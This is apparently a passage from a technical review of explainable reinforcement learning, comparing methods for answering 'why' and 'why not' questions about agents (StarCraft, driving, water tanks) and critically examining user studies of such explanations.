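Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car changes lanes in 60 of 100 simulations. Its trip takes 40 seconds on average when it changes lanes and 52 when it doesn't, while collisions are equally rare. The car therefore changed lanes to save time. Suppose also that the vehicle ahead slows down in 60 simulations, and the car changes lanes in 54 of these but in only 6 of the other 40. The slowing vehicle is then the main outside cause. In the published example, the first answer is "to decrease the time to reach the goal". When the passenger asks why changing lanes was faster, the answer is that the other vehicle is slower and is decelerating.

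The last two steps follow Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick the causes most consistently associated with the outcome. Gyevnar and colleagues tested the method on driving scenarios that experts had already explained in writing. It picked causes that agreed with the experts', even with many other vehicles around, and the results stayed similar when the number of simulations and the simulator's accuracy changed. Participants in a user study rated its explanations, on average, at least as highly as those written by other people.

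The simulator now replaces the causal graph, but someone has to have built it. Driving is a favorable case because planning software for self-driving cars often includes a simulator. The last step can also mistake correlation for causation. If two vehicles ahead always brake together because of the same traffic jam, the classifier can't separate their effects, and it may identify the one that the car ignored as the cause. Setting one vehicle's behavior by hand in the simulator, while leaving the other unchanged, would show which one affected the car's decision.

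The method also accepts questions about actions that the car didn't take, but it has the same trouble with rarely tried actions. If the passenger asks why the car didn't pull over, and it pulls over in none of the 100 simulations, there is no average to compare. The program would have to force the car to pull over and simulate what follows. This is safe in a simulator, but Yu and colleagues' agent never did it with its workers.

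## Other ways to answer "why not B?"

Gyevnar and colleagues' traffic program and several other methods need a simulator but no causal graph. All of them could address why the StarCraft agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. Some simulate the agent building barracks instead and compare what follows. Others look for a different state in which the agent would have chosen barracks.

The examples below reuse two invented futures from earlier. In one, the agent builds a depot, ends up with 30 units and destroys 14 enemy units. In the other, it builds barracks, ends up with 23 units and destroys 10.

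### Turning the question into a strategy

Someone who asks "why not barracks?" may have a whole plan in mind. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, therefore turn the question into a policy. Their program adds a bonus to the agent's own estimates of long-run reward:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

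Q_t is the action values the agent learned, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions the viewer proposed. The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the present state, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behavior. The agent can also depart from the viewer's plan wherever another action has a high enough value to outweigh the bonus.

The program then works as follows:

1. Simulate the most likely future under each policy, using a transition model that is either given or learned.
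2. Translate the states and results into concepts a person understands. A set of classifiers does this, each trained to recognize one concept.
3. Report the concepts that appear in the agent's future and not in the alternative one, or the differences in both directions.

The printed formula for the bonus wouldn't work in StarCraft. It subtracts the immediate reward of the agent's action from that of the viewer's action and multiplies the difference by a positive factor. Depots and barracks both bring no immediate reward, so the bonus is zero and the "barracks" policy keeps building depots. When the agent's action has the higher immediate reward, the bonus is negative and discourages the action it should promote. According to the accompanying text, the bonus is meant to raise the value of the viewer's action just above that of the agent's. If a depot is worth 20 in the long run and barracks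 18, a bonus slightly above 2 does that.

Once this is fixed, the answer depends on which concepts someone has defined. Suppose they include "marines are waiting for room" and "the agent destroys enemy units". The agent destroys enemy units in both futures, so the comparison drops that concept, and the viewer never learns that the totals differ, 14 against 10. Marines wait for room only in the barracks future, so the two-way comparison includes that concept, but the one-way version leaves it out. Even the two-way comparison only lists the crowding as something that happens, whereas a causal chain would connect it to the smaller army.

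van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for a small grid world and asked which helped more. People favored explanations of a strategy over explanations of a single action, and they favored ample information. This measured preference, not understanding, and in such a simple world the best single action was usually obvious anyway. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether describing a policy by its contrast with a known one helps. Complete descriptions generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. A listener has to keep the known policy in mind to use the contrast, which takes effort.

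### Showing what the other action leads to

The simplest use of a simulator is to show both futures on a screen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this with a program called COViz. It makes the agent take its second-best action, lets the ordinary policy continue for a fixed number of steps, then returns to the original state and plays the agent's real choice. A video shows both together. The program can also rank states by how much the agent's estimated value differs between the ends of the two futures, and show only the top few.

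For the depot question, a viewer would watch one army grow to 30 and the other to 23. This works without a causal graph, but the program must be able to restore any earlier state of the game. The simulation would also have to be long enough. Amitai and colleagues used seven steps, which suits a car changing lanes but could end before a new depot affects a battle. Unless the program let the viewer choose the alternative, it would show building barracks only if that were the second-best action.

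The COViz user study used a simulated highway. Three agents earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. One got 8 for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the right-most lane. Participants saw four scenarios for each agent and judged which of two rewards it prioritized. The study compared COViz with reward decomposition, shown as bars for each type of reward.

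Study 1 had 115 participants after exclusions, and each saw one type of explanation. In study 2, each of the 49 participants saw the videos, the bars and the combination, with a different agent each time. The table gives the average share of correct judgments.

| Explanation | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded play only | 0.31 | – |
| Videos of both outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
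| Videos and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than everything else, and the videos and bars did not differ significantly from each other. Participants in study 2 always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them with it. Study 1 doesn't have this problem, and its result is nearly the same.

The scores for videos alone and bars alone are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, but if people chose between two rewards, guessing would get half the answers right, and both scores would be below that. The description would make sense if guessing were right only a third of the time, for instance because people could also answer that the agent valued both rewards equally. Either way, people learned little about the agent's preferences from videos alone.

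The combination helped people most, but in study 2, 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked the videos first. Satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between conditions in either study, so these ratings alone would not have shown the combination's advantage.

Neither study compares the videos with causal chains. Amitai and colleagues left out causal explanations because these typically need extra information, such as a graph. The task also differed from a "why not" question, since participants inferred the agent's general preferences and didn't have to explain a single choice.

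Any method that forces a single action may show little difference between the two choices, because the agent can go straight back to its original path. This happened when Amitai and colleagues picked states where the agent's estimates for its best and alternative actions differed most, and the two videos came out almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which is closer to van der Waa and colleagues' approach.

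### Finding the reward that made the difference

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also simulate both futures, but put the difference into words. While the agent trains, they train an extra model for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. They call these models influence predictors. Each one learns from the agent's experience by the rule

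U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The absolute value means that a penalty and a prize of the same size have the same influence. The program averages each influence along the two futures and reports the sources that affect one future more. In their example, a robot explains that going up brings it near the stairs, while going down "feels safer".

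An influence measures how close a reward is, not how likely the agent is to get it. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for falling down the stairs, γ is 0.9, and a path passes squares that are 3, 2, 1 and 2 steps from the stairs. The influences are 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0.9, which average about 0.90. A path that stays 6 steps away averages 0.59. The program would explain the longer path by the danger of the stairs. But if the robot never slips, neither path leads to a fall, and the agent may have chosen the longer one for another reason.

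In StarCraft, the answer might be that depots take the agent through states more strongly influenced by the reward for destroying enemy units. The viewer learns which reward favored the depot, but not that the depot made room for marines. The method needs a simulator or a learned model of the game, a list of reward sources, and access to the agent's training, so someone who has only the finished agent can't use it as published.

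Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether the influences are related to the agent's actions. In a small grid world, the action with the highest positive minus negative influence matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the influences reached 76%. Agreement was 83% in states where at least one influence was above 0.1. As with Madumal and colleagues' task prediction, it would help to know how often always guessing the agent's most common action would have been correct.

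The explanations helped people predict this agent. In a study with 81 participants, 86% of those who saw them got both predictions right, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. The figures for two other kinds of explanation, a map of the agent's values and a comparison of average values, were 63% and 67%, and the new method's lead over these wasn't statistically significant. Unlike the other two, the new explanations also named the dangerous objects, so the names may have helped as much as the influences.

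### Finding what would have gone better

After a lost battle, a viewer may want to know which decision to blame. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) search for the best alternative to a recorded sequence of actions that differs from it in at most k actions.

The search works backward from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward obtainable over the last r steps from state s with at most c changes left. At each step the program compares two totals:

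- keep the recorded action, collect its reward, and continue with c changes left
- switch to the best other action, collect its reward, and continue with c − 1

It keeps the larger total and repeats this for each earlier step, back to the first, to find the best plan. The alternative run can reach different states by chance, so the result is a policy that gives the best action for each state.

Unlike the forecasts of Madumal's and Yu's groups, this method is meant to hold the randomness fixed, as a counterfactual in Pearl's sense requires. It uses a Gumbel-Max model, which adds a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability, then selects the state with the highest total. The program infers which random numbers could have produced the recorded events and reuses them for the alternative actions.

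The problem is that the answer can depend on the choice of noise model. Suppose building a depot leads to a large army 70% of the time, and building barracks does so 50% of the time. If the agent builds a depot and gets a small army, different noise models can give different answers about what barracks would have led to.

Under the Gumbel-Max model, the army would certainly have been small. The model is counterfactually stable, meaning the outcome can change only if the new action makes the recorded outcome relatively less likely. Barracks raise the chance of a small army from 30% to 50%, so the outcome stays the same. If luck with barracks were independent of luck with depots, the chance of a large army would be 50%. If barracks would have produced a large army in every game where depots failed, it would be 100%. All three models fit the recorded games equally well.

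A game like the earlier raid game, where barracks did better only if the enemy attacked, could violate the stability assumption. The Gumbel-Max model can also give odd results when the recorded event carries no relevant information. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has a three-state example in which the observed transition is no evidence about which of two unobserved states would be likelier in the alternative case, yet the model raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. When nobody knows the mechanism, it is more honest to report lower and upper bounds, as that paper does alongside the Gumbel-Max results. In the army example, the bounds would be 0% and 100%, which at least makes it obvious that the data aren't enough to answer the question.

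Tsirtsis and colleagues applied their method to records of therapy for depression, treating the theme a therapist chose for each session as the action. For most of the 73 patients, changing up to three themes would have improved the outcome only modestly. For one patient with an estimated improvement of 9.5%, the method recommended replacing some sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on becoming more active, and a clinical researcher found this change sensible. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that how useful the results are depends crucially on their causal model.

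For the StarCraft viewer, the program could find that training marines at step 12 would have been the best single change. This would help someone improve the agent, but it doesn't answer a question about barracks. It also doesn't explain why the agent chose as it did, since the agent couldn't have predicted how chance events would turn out.

### Changing the state until the agent chooses differently

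A counterfactual state is a state close to the real one in which the agent would take another action. The idea comes from classification programs, where a refused loan applicant might learn what change to the application would get it approved. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the idea doesn't carry over directly to agents, because an agent's choice also depends on its goals and plans and is part of a sequence. Two states described by nearly identical numbers may be many actions apart, or one may be impossible to reach from the other.

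*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways to find such a state. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) trains a neural network to turn a state in which the agent takes one action into a realistic state in which it takes another. The other three are versions of *RACCER* (2023), which searches the states the agent could reach for ones that are few actions away, likely under the agent's own policy, and unlikely to be prevented by chance. The original version uses a tree search from the present state. RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary search of possible futures, and RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and changes the past.

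Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a depot. An explanation from RACCER-Advance might be that the agent will build barracks once it has lost one of the three. One from RACCER-Rewind might be that the agent would be building barracks now if it had trained marines a minute ago instead of building its third barracks. Both explanations come from running the agent's own policy, so they avoid the main weakness of the surrogate tree in *Distal Explanations*, which is that the tree's thresholds may differ from the agent's.

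The test used a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, in which an agent moves bikes to prevent shortages. Each state has 38 features. The researchers selected 100 states in which the agent's choice mattered a lot.

| Method | Time per answer | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
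| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL is fast only after roughly 15 hours of training. It can generate impossible states, such as a station with more bikes than it can hold, because it doesn't account for how features affect one another. The RACCER versions avoid this by visiting only states that the environment produces.

All four methods found an answer for 99% of the states, but any change of action counted as a success. An action consists of a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, so moving seven bikes instead of six would have been enough. Answering "why not b?" is harder, and could be much harder, because it requires finding a state in which the agent takes the particular action a viewer asked about.

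Even the sparsest answers change about 12 of the 38 features. That is a lot to read, and the viewer has to guess which changes mattered. The researchers also measured closeness to the original state. They write that RACCER did slightly better on this, although its tree search has the lowest score in their table, where higher is better. The four scores are so similar that the discrepancy hardly matters. They didn't test whether the explanations help people, and they list this as a limitation.

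Requiring plausible states can rule out useful ones. For the Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, a search through reachable states will rarely find one where the paddle and the ball are at different heights. The most revealing state, with the ball high and the opponent's paddle low, doesn't occur in normal play. A generator might produce it, but a plausibility test might then reject it.

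Generated states can reveal what an agent ignores. *GANterfactual-RL* includes a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own laser cannon. When the method generated screens meant to make the agent do the complete opposite, the cannon stayed where it was. This is a useful clue for a viewer who knows that the cannon's position should matter.

### Asking in ordinary language

All these methods require someone to choose the right tool and set it up. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, give that job to a language model. One copy of the model, the coordinator, reads the question and selects a tool. Another describes the resulting graphs in words. For "why not" questions, the system can simulate three kinds of alternative:

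- **An action.** It replaces the agent's action with the proposed one for a stated period, not just for one step.
- **A behavior.** It changes the agent's actions to match a description such as "more conservative".
- **A policy.** It writes a program for a different strategy and runs it.

For a behavior, the system uses the formula

new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

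A value of α between 0 and 1 makes changes more gradual. Suppose a pump is at 4 volts, the agent raises it to 8 and keeps it there, and the user asks for a conservative version with α = 0.3. The voltage rises to 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.2, then to 5.2 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 6.04. An α above 1 makes the voltage overshoot the agent's value.

For a new policy, one copy of the model writes the code and another checks whether the simulated run matches the request. If there is an error, a third copy suggests a fix, and the system tries again up to a limit.

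A StarCraft viewer could ask why the agent doesn't spend the next minute building barracks, or why it doesn't always build three barracks before its second depot. The system would simulate either plan and report the resulting armies and rewards. The behavior option wouldn't work here because no action is 30% of the way between building barracks and building a depot.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on four connected water tanks, where an agent controls two pumps to keep two of the tanks at set levels. On 90 questions they had written or generated themselves, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time with a few examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. In a separate test with ten requests for new policies, the copy that suggests fixes reduced the number of attempts and failures.

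These scores measure whether the system runs the simulation the user asked for, not whether it explains the result correctly. Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations only by reading examples, without a user study, and one example shows why that isn't enough. A user asks why the agent doesn't do the opposite for a while, to prevent the level in tank 1 from first moving the wrong way. In the main text, the simulation shows that this helps tank 1 at once but makes the same problem worse in tank 2. In the full answer, printed in the appendix, the system omits the benefit and says that the opposite action "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilizes both tanks. The system checks the code for new policies but has no similar check on its explanations.

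The answer attributes the result to "strong hydraulic coupling" between the tanks. The simulation produces only graphs of levels and rewards, so this mechanism comes from the language model, whose instructions include a written description of the system. That description partly replaces a hand-drawn causal graph, but nobody can trace a particular causal link from it to the answer.

### Outcomes without a mechanism

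Simulators have the advantage of not depending on which causal arrows somebody chose to draw. A StarCraft simulator, for example, would include the marines lost in an attack even if nobody had thought of them. Simulators can also use the agent's real policy for every later step, and they can handle actions, such as pump voltages, that the action influence model can't.

However, a simulator can show that building barracks leads to an army of 23 instead of 30 without showing whether the reason is lack of room, lack of money or an enemy raid. A viewer who expects the agent to behave similarly in the next game needs to know the reason. If it was lack of room, for example, the agent should stop preferring depots once it has plenty of them. A causal chain shows the reason if its graph is right.

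A simulator that lets someone edit the state could supply part of the mechanism without a complete graph. One could rerun the barracks future without the limit on army size. If the army then reaches 30, lack of room explains the gap. If it stays at 23, something else does. The person running the test still has to think of room as a possible cause, just as they would to draw the arrow, but the test can show that the guess is wrong.

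Simulated outcomes, like Madumal and colleagues' first model, show what an action leads to but not why the agent chose it. Of the methods here, only the search for counterfactual states directly tests what would change the agent's choice, but it doesn't explain why the new choice would be a good one.

None of these approaches dominates the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Nearly 90 of them make the policy itself readable, by training a readable policy from the start or by imitating an opaque one, most often with a decision tree. The survey describes methods that look for a change to the state as under-represented, as do Gajcin and Dusparic. Its coverage ends before *TalkToAgent*, so it can't show whether language models have since made "why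 not" questions more common.

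## What the experiments with people show

Madumal's group published two studies in 2020 that tested causal explanations on people. One had 120 participants and used the original method, and the other had 90 and added distal actions. Both relied mainly on task prediction, in which participants watched an agent, asked about its actions, and then predicted what it would do next in new clips.

### Four groups watching one agent

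Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them evenly into four groups. One group got explanations from the action influence model. Another got explanations from a more detailed version, whose graph also included atomic actions, the small steps that make up a larger action. The third got explanations that followed a template from Khan and colleagues and named a relevant variable the action was likely to increase. The last group saw only the game, without explanations.

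Participants first learned to tell the agent's actions apart. They then watched five 15-second clips of a recorded game. After each clip, those in the explanation groups could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked, and each answer appeared as text beside a diagram. Participants also filled in a satisfaction questionnaire after every clip.

Participants then watched eight new 10-second clips and picked the agent's next action from a short list. In four of the clips, the behavior followed a causal chain that participants had already seen, but with different numbers. The other four showed new behavior that participants could work out by combining chains. The session ended with a questionnaire about trust.

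A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would therefore score 8, nearly as much as the average participant without explanations. In practice, hardly anyone chose that answer. When Madumal and colleagues rescored the test with 0 points for it, no group's average fell by more than 0.1, which works out at about six such answers out of 960. The scores therefore translate almost directly into correct predictions:

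| Explanation | Mean score (out of 16) | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56 |
| None | 8.53 | 53 |

Causal explanations raised the number of correct predictions by about 1.2 out of eight. We can't tell how far each group scored above chance, because the paper is unclear about whether "I don't know" was one of three options or a fourth. Guessing would get 33% right if there were three actions to choose from and 50% if there were two. If there were two, the group without explanations would have learned almost nothing from watching the agent.

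The four averages differed significantly (p = 0.003). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the type of explanation made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Madumal and colleagues then compared each pair of groups, with a correction for the number of comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p |
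|---|---|---|---|
| Causal − none | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
| Causal − relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed − none | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
| Detailed − relevant variables | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |
| Causal − detailed | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables − none | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 |

The ordinary causal explanations beat both relevant variables and no explanation. (The paper's running text swaps the p-values for these two comparisons.) The group given the detailed version didn't differ significantly from any other group, so the study doesn't show that the extra detail did harm or that the detailed explanations helped.

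Within the causal group, people who asked more questions didn't score significantly better (p = 0.33). That is slightly surprising if the answers were what helped, but 30 people are too few to tell whether asking more questions helps, and the people who asked most may have been the most confused.

### Ratings and trust

The satisfaction and trust questionnaires came from Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 paper *Metrics for Explainable AI*, and both use a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the causal group's average satisfaction ratings were than those of two other groups.

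| Rating | Above relevant variables | Above none |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.87 (p = 0.012) | 0.71 (p = 0.061) |
| Sufficient detail | 1.01 (p = 0.002) | 0.75 (p = 0.039) |
| Satisfying | 0.74 (p = 0.029) | 0.63 (p = 0.082) |
| Understanding | 0.40 (p = 0.316) | 0.33 (p = 0.497) |

Only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than with no explanation. The figures imply that people who got the relevant-variable explanations gave slightly lower ratings on all four questions than people who got no explanation.

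The rating for understanding is an exception. Participants given causal explanations predicted what the agent would do significantly better than those given relevant variables or no explanation, but they didn't report understanding the agent significantly better.

Madumal and colleagues expected better understanding to increase trust. They found no significant differences in how confident people felt in the agent or in how predictable, reliable and safe they thought it was. They suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that the agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent did play badly, the null result isn't a failure, because a good explanation shouldn't make people trust a poor player more.

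### The same test in three scenarios

The 90 participants in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* each went through three scenarios built with StarCraft II. The adversarial scenario is the familiar one with depots, barracks and marines. In the rescue scenario, the agent must find a missing unit and fly it back to base. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each control part of the map and build a series of structures to get an "elite" unit, which the participant must then transport.

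Each participant got causal explanations in one scenario, distal explanations in another, and none in the third. The researchers varied the pairings so that 30 people saw each combination of scenario and explanation type. Everyone answered four test questions per scenario, which gives 120 answers per combination. In the collaborative scenario, participants answered what they would do next to help the agent, so their answers weren't strictly predictions of what the agent would do.

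| Scenario | None (%) | Causal (%) | Distal (%) | Causal vs none, p (z-test / t-test) | Distal vs causal, p (z-test / t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38 | 53 | 60 | 0.019 / 0.056 | 0.297 / 0.325 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 | 0.130 / 0.169 | 0.095 / 0.221 |
| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 | 0.518 / 0.537 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |

(The paper prints the causal share in the adversarial scenario as both 53% and 50%. Its test statistics fit 53%, or 64 correct answers out of 120.)

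Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios on both tests, but they beat causal explanations only in the collaborative one. Causal explanations beat no explanation only in the adversarial scenario, and only on the z-test.

The z-test treats the 120 answers as independent, although each person gave four of them. If some people are better at the task than others, this makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The t-test compares people's scores, which suits the data better, but its p-values match a test that pairs each participant with someone in the other group. The groups in each scenario contained different people, so there was no natural way to pair them. A borderline result like 0.019 against 0.056 is weak evidence either way.

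The 90-person study is consistent with the 120-person result. In the adversarial scenario, causal explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 15 percentage points in both studies, from 53% to 68% in one and from 38% to 53% in the other. The difference was harder to tell from chance in the 90-person study because it had half as many predictions per person. The benefit was smaller in the other scenarios, at 9 points in the rescue scenario and 4 in the collaborative one. Averaged over the three scenarios, people got 58% right with causal explanations and 49% without. Causal explanations probably help people predict an agent in the depots-and-barracks game, but there is much less reason to expect the same benefit elsewhere.

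In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations did 31 points better than causal ones. *Distal Explanations* leaves the reason to further research. They may have helped because they name an action the agent is working toward, which a partner needs to know to choose a helpful next step. If so, a plain forecast such as "the agent will build a factory soon" might have worked as well, but no group received one. The distal explanations also took their contrasts from the surrogate tree instead of the structural equations, so the study can't separate the effect of the distal action from the effect of the tree.

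The satisfaction ratings show a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, 42% of the understanding ratings for distal explanations were the maximum of 5, compared with 19% for causal ones, and the other three ratings differed about as much. In the other scenarios, the only significant difference was for sufficient detail in the adversarial one (56% against 40%). At the end, participants also used sliders to compare the two kinds of explanation side by side, but the paper doesn't report these results separately.

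### What neither study isolates

Both studies compared explanation methods as a whole. No participants received the same information without the contrast, so neither study shows whether the contrast helped. Participants could ask either "why" or "why not" questions, and neither paper reports how many of each they asked. If most people asked "why?", the scores are little help in judging contrastive answers. Even a benefit from the "why not" answers would be weak evidence for the theory, because the answer in the published example doesn't depend on the foil.

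The experiments also did not compare a complete chain with a minimally complete one. In the depots-and-barracks graph, the two are identical anyway. The detailed group in the 120-person study started from a larger graph, so that study does not make the comparison either.

The benefit may also have come from the diagram. In the 120-person study, people who got causal explanations saw part of the causal graph next to each answer. They could have learned from the graph alone that barracks lead to marines and marines to attacks. The relevant-variable group also saw a diagram, of states and actions, so simply having a diagram can't explain the difference between the groups. But no group saw the causal graph without the answers, so the study didn't measure how much the answers added.

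In the 120-person study, participants also made all their predictions about one agent in one recorded game. More participants would make the result more certain for that agent, but would not show whether it applies to other agents.

### Later tests of contrast

The closest test of contrast itself, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), used a different type of agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and preferences ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention). Explanations of such a program can give its real reasons instead of estimates from a surrogate.

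Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer. Suppose an agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two parts remain: the agent had its own card, and it prefers using that one. In 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length as the full answer grew beyond ten parts.

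In the experiment, people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff analyzed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). But neither kind changed trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two situations, people given full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

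Other results were mixed. When participants saw both explanations, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Participants rated their understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six situations (p = 0.041). Even if contrast made no difference, six tests would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

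In one situation where people preferred the full version, the foil was tossing the pancake instead of using a spatula, so the program left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Readers who had never thought of tossing it may have wanted that fact, which could be why people liked the contrastive version less. Winikoff recommends letting users specify the foil themselves.

This experiment can't show whether contrast improves understanding, because participants never had to predict anything. The contrastive explanations were also shorter, so brevity might account for the extra trust. Winikoff cites an earlier study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding compared with plain "why" explanations, but did help people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss.

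*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares one-sided and contrastive explanations of an AI system's advice to people making decisions. The foil in the contrastive explanations can be the choice the system expects the person to make, the choice the person has actually entered, or a random alternative. A random foil keeps the contrastive form but is not based on what the person was thinking, so including it can separate the effect of having a contrast from the effect of having the right one. However, the participants are making decisions themselves, which is a different task from working out what an agent will do.

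### A later test of causal graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested their strategy graphs on eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. Each player answered one question with a causal graph for the current state and another without it. Without the graph, players could look back at earlier states and see how much each feature contributed to the agent's decision.

All eight answers given with the graph were correct, compared with four of the eight given without it. If each player answered one question in each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. Even if the graph made no difference, all four would differ in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and not designed for statistical comparisons.

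Some of the benefit may also come from participants reading the answer off the graph. One of the sample questions is which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graph contains arrows from enemy units to friendly ones. Answering this way is a fair use of a graph, but it is easier than predicting an agent's next action from an explanation of an earlier one.

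The players rated the graphs highly. On average, they rated their agreement that the graph for a state helped them understand the agent at 4.63 out of 5, and that it let them anticipate the agent's next moves at 4.00. They gave no such ratings for the other condition, so these scores have no baseline. One player didn't understand two arrows showing that heavy and ranged units each reduce the other's numbers until the experimenter explained that they represent a trade-off.

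This study doesn't test contrastive answers or causal chains from an action to its rewards. There seems to be no published study since 2020 that repeats either of the Madumal group's experiments or compares complete chains with minimally complete ones.

### Predicting an agent, liking an explanation and learning the truth

People can predict an agent well from a false explanation. For example, a viewer who wrongly believes that the Pong agent follows the ball will still predict nearly every move in an ordinary game, and will probably find the explanation satisfying. A true explanation may be too long or too general to help anyone predict the agent's moves.

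Predicting an agent's next action is also different from knowing its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. They gave 100 people four types of explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

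| Explanation | Goals identified (%) | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over 40 steps | 34.9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| The next action in words | 28.7 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Map of influential parts of the screen | 22.5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People who read exactly what the agent would do next identified its goal barely more often than chance. They still rated their understanding almost as highly as they did with the videos, which led to correct answers nearly twice as often. The reward forecasts came second in accuracy and last in both ratings. Their accuracy came mostly from one goal, losing a life, which was easy to spot because it was the only one with negative rewards.

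Confidence was an equally poor guide to whether people were right. When the explanation gave the next action in words, people who felt "very confident" were right 21% of the time, compared with 29% for those who felt "unconfident". Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reported ratings can't establish whether an explanation works. Amitai and colleagues' participants likewise tended to rank the most helpful explanation last.

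People can also be similarly satisfied with explanations that differ in how much they help. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then saw how its behavior had changed. Average satisfaction was similar whether they saw the change on the same game board (4.98), on boards with an especially noticeable contrast (4.90) or on random boards (4.61). But people who saw the noticeable contrasts were the most willing to let the agent take over, and their agents had the best final scores.

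People also don't reliably prefer true explanations. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) collected 1,106 responses from 40 people about explanations of an agent's behavior, including some explanations written by a language model. Participants liked explanations about equally whether or not they contained invented details. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying heavily on human ratings can reward explanations for being persuasive.

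A bad explanation may make predictions worse. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation, and predicted again. The paper's method gives a language model the agent's decision path. With this method, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with explanations based on states alone, and 18 times as high as with a fixed template. This suggests that people did worse with the states or the template than with no explanation.

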